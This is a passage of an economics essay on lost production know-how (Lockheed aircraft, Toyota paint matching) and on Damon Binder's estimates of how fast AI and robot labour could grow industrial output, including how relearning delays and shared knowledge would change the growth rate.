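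In this example, most of the factory's output eventually only replaces lost knowledge. After ten years it has made 1,200 airplanes but has the experience of 200. A producer that forgot nothing would have six times as much experience and costs about 44% lower, without any special foresight. An AI system that remembered every repair might gain a lot this way, if the repairs were what mattered and someone reported them to it.

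It is unclear why Lockheed lost knowledge when the car plant kept its knowledge through a change of workers. People in a car plant repeat each task many times a day, so they may have more reason to build the solution to a problem into a fixture, while people who make a few airplanes a month may just remember it.

### What the records leave out

Car factories also lose know-how, especially between models. An engineer who used to prepare Toyota factories for new models has described their trouble with paint. A new model usually brought five or six new colours. Staff in Japan defined the colours worldwide, but each country's factory often bought its paint materials and bumpers locally. Even with the same paint, a resin bumper could come out a slightly different shade from the metal body. The difference was hard to see by eye, but it failed the standard for launch.

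The engineers ran several rounds of trials before each launch. They adjusted the pigments and the process, talked to suppliers about their materials, and repainted test parts until the colours matched. This worked, but it put pressure on the schedule, and at the next launch they rediscovered some of the same adjustments. The earlier results were scattered across reports, spreadsheets, suppliers' emails and people's memories.

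By this account, the engineers knew what they were losing. But each launch had its own budget and often its own team, and no budget covered records that would help only the next launch. The cost of repeating old trials never appeared in the accounts, because everyone treated it as normal schedule pressure. A senior manager could insist on better records, but the practice tended to end when that manager left. This is one person's recollection of one company, though the incentives it describes probably exist in many others.

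A superior reader could recover a lot from such disorganised records. It could read every email and spreadsheet from every plant, and might notice that pale colours failed wherever the bumpers were made from a certain kind of resin. No engineer had time to read everything, and perhaps none had access to all the files.

How much the reader could recover depends on what people wrote down. Suppose, as a simplification, that the mismatch in shade is

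mismatch = a·p + r

where p is the amount of a pigment, a is how strongly the pigment affects the shade, and r is the effect of the local resin, which nobody measured. During one launch the resin stays the same. If the records include two trials with different amounts of pigment, the reader can work out a from the difference, without knowing r. At the next launch, with a new resin, one trial would show how far off the shade was, and the reader could calculate the correction. A second trial would confirm it.

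If the engineers saved only the final recipe for each old resin, the reader would know how much pigment worked but not how the shade responds to a change. The failed trials show that, but they are the ones people are most likely to throw away.

To find r for a resin that nobody has tested, someone would have to measure the material or paint a sample, because reading alone would not reveal it. If nobody measured an old material when it was in use, it is usually too late to do so now, unless a supplier kept a piece. But a factory that started saving samples and records of its failed trials today would make a future reader's job much easier.

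### Growth without new inventions

All of this matters less if industry can grow quickly using only existing knowledge. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder argues that it can. AGI here means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Binder calculates that if robots and AI replaced workers, physical output could double about once a year using American production methods from 2017.

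The calculation uses government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment each one owns. As a simplified example with one industry, suppose $100 of equipment makes $150 of goods a year. Materials and power use up $70 of that, and replacing worn-out equipment takes another $10. The remaining $70 can go into new equipment, so the stock grows at a rate of 70% a year and, with continuous reinvestment, doubles in about a year. The full calculation finds the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together, since industries such as steel and machinery need each other's products.

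Robots are a small part of the total. If one costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labour worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) also allows for costlier mining and construction delays. Output then doubles in between nine months and 1.2 years, depending on how intensively factories run. These figures assume that industry reinvests all of its output. If people consumed half of it, Binder estimates that doubling would take 20 months.

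Today's economy makes too little machinery to start at that pace. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

If the calculation is right, a great deal of growth requires no progress along any experience curve, so the ten-thousandth factory can be as inefficient as the first. Binder considers the estimate conservative partly because it ignores the savings that come with volume. A reader who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an introduction to an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

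### When the people who know are gone

The tables list steel, electricity and wages, but not what the workers know. Binder replaces the wages with the cost of robots and computing, which assumes that a robot can do the job as well as the person did. In the comments on his series, he says he assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already done. So even though the method is old, the new workers would have to learn whatever the old ones never wrote down.

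He replies that tacit knowledge, skill that people have but find hard to put into words, is not limited to manual work. An AI that could do every remote job would already have to be good at acquiring it, and its owners could copy what one machine learned to all the others. He also suspects that existing text and video contain more of this knowledge than critics assume.

The reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument, which is now that industry would still have a lot to learn but machines would learn it quickly. The car plant gives some support, since a new shift could take over without repeating the first shift's mistakes, but that shift joined a plant full of experienced people. At Toyota, by the engineer's account, a few engineers often held the best understanding of a process, and much of it left with them.

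The slow start helps here. Binder thinks factories might employ more people at first, while the boom lasts, and robots could learn alongside them. He also argues that if one task in 20 resisted automation, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That works for plugging in cables, but less well for matching paint, which the freed workers would also have to learn.

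Suppose that robots do have to relearn something in every new factory. In the single-industry example, a delay of τ years before new equipment becomes productive lowers the growth rate g from 0.7 to the value that satisfies

g·e^(gτ) = 0.7

A half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.3 years, and a one-year delay lengthens it to about 1.5. A factory whose output climbs steadily from nothing to full volume over two years loses about as much output as one that opens a year late. If every industry ramped up that slowly, growth would be noticeably slower, but the economy would still double in under two years.

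The delays would matter more if they affected something every other industry needed. Commenters on Binder's series suggested advanced chips, because expanding such a complicated industry is slow. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment required, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. But size would not help if the new plants could not raise their yields.

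Robots might at least share knowledge better than firms do. Irwin and Klenow estimated that chipmakers learn about 0.3 times as much from another firm's output as from their own. At that rate, each of ten equal chipmakers has the experience of 3.7 firms. If one AI system ran all ten plants and every lesson applied everywhere, each plant would have the experience of ten, and at a learning rate of 20% its costs would be about 27% lower than the separate firms' costs. The real gain would be smaller because some lessons would not apply everywhere. For example, a robot that received everything a robot in another country knew about paint would still have to test the local bumpers.
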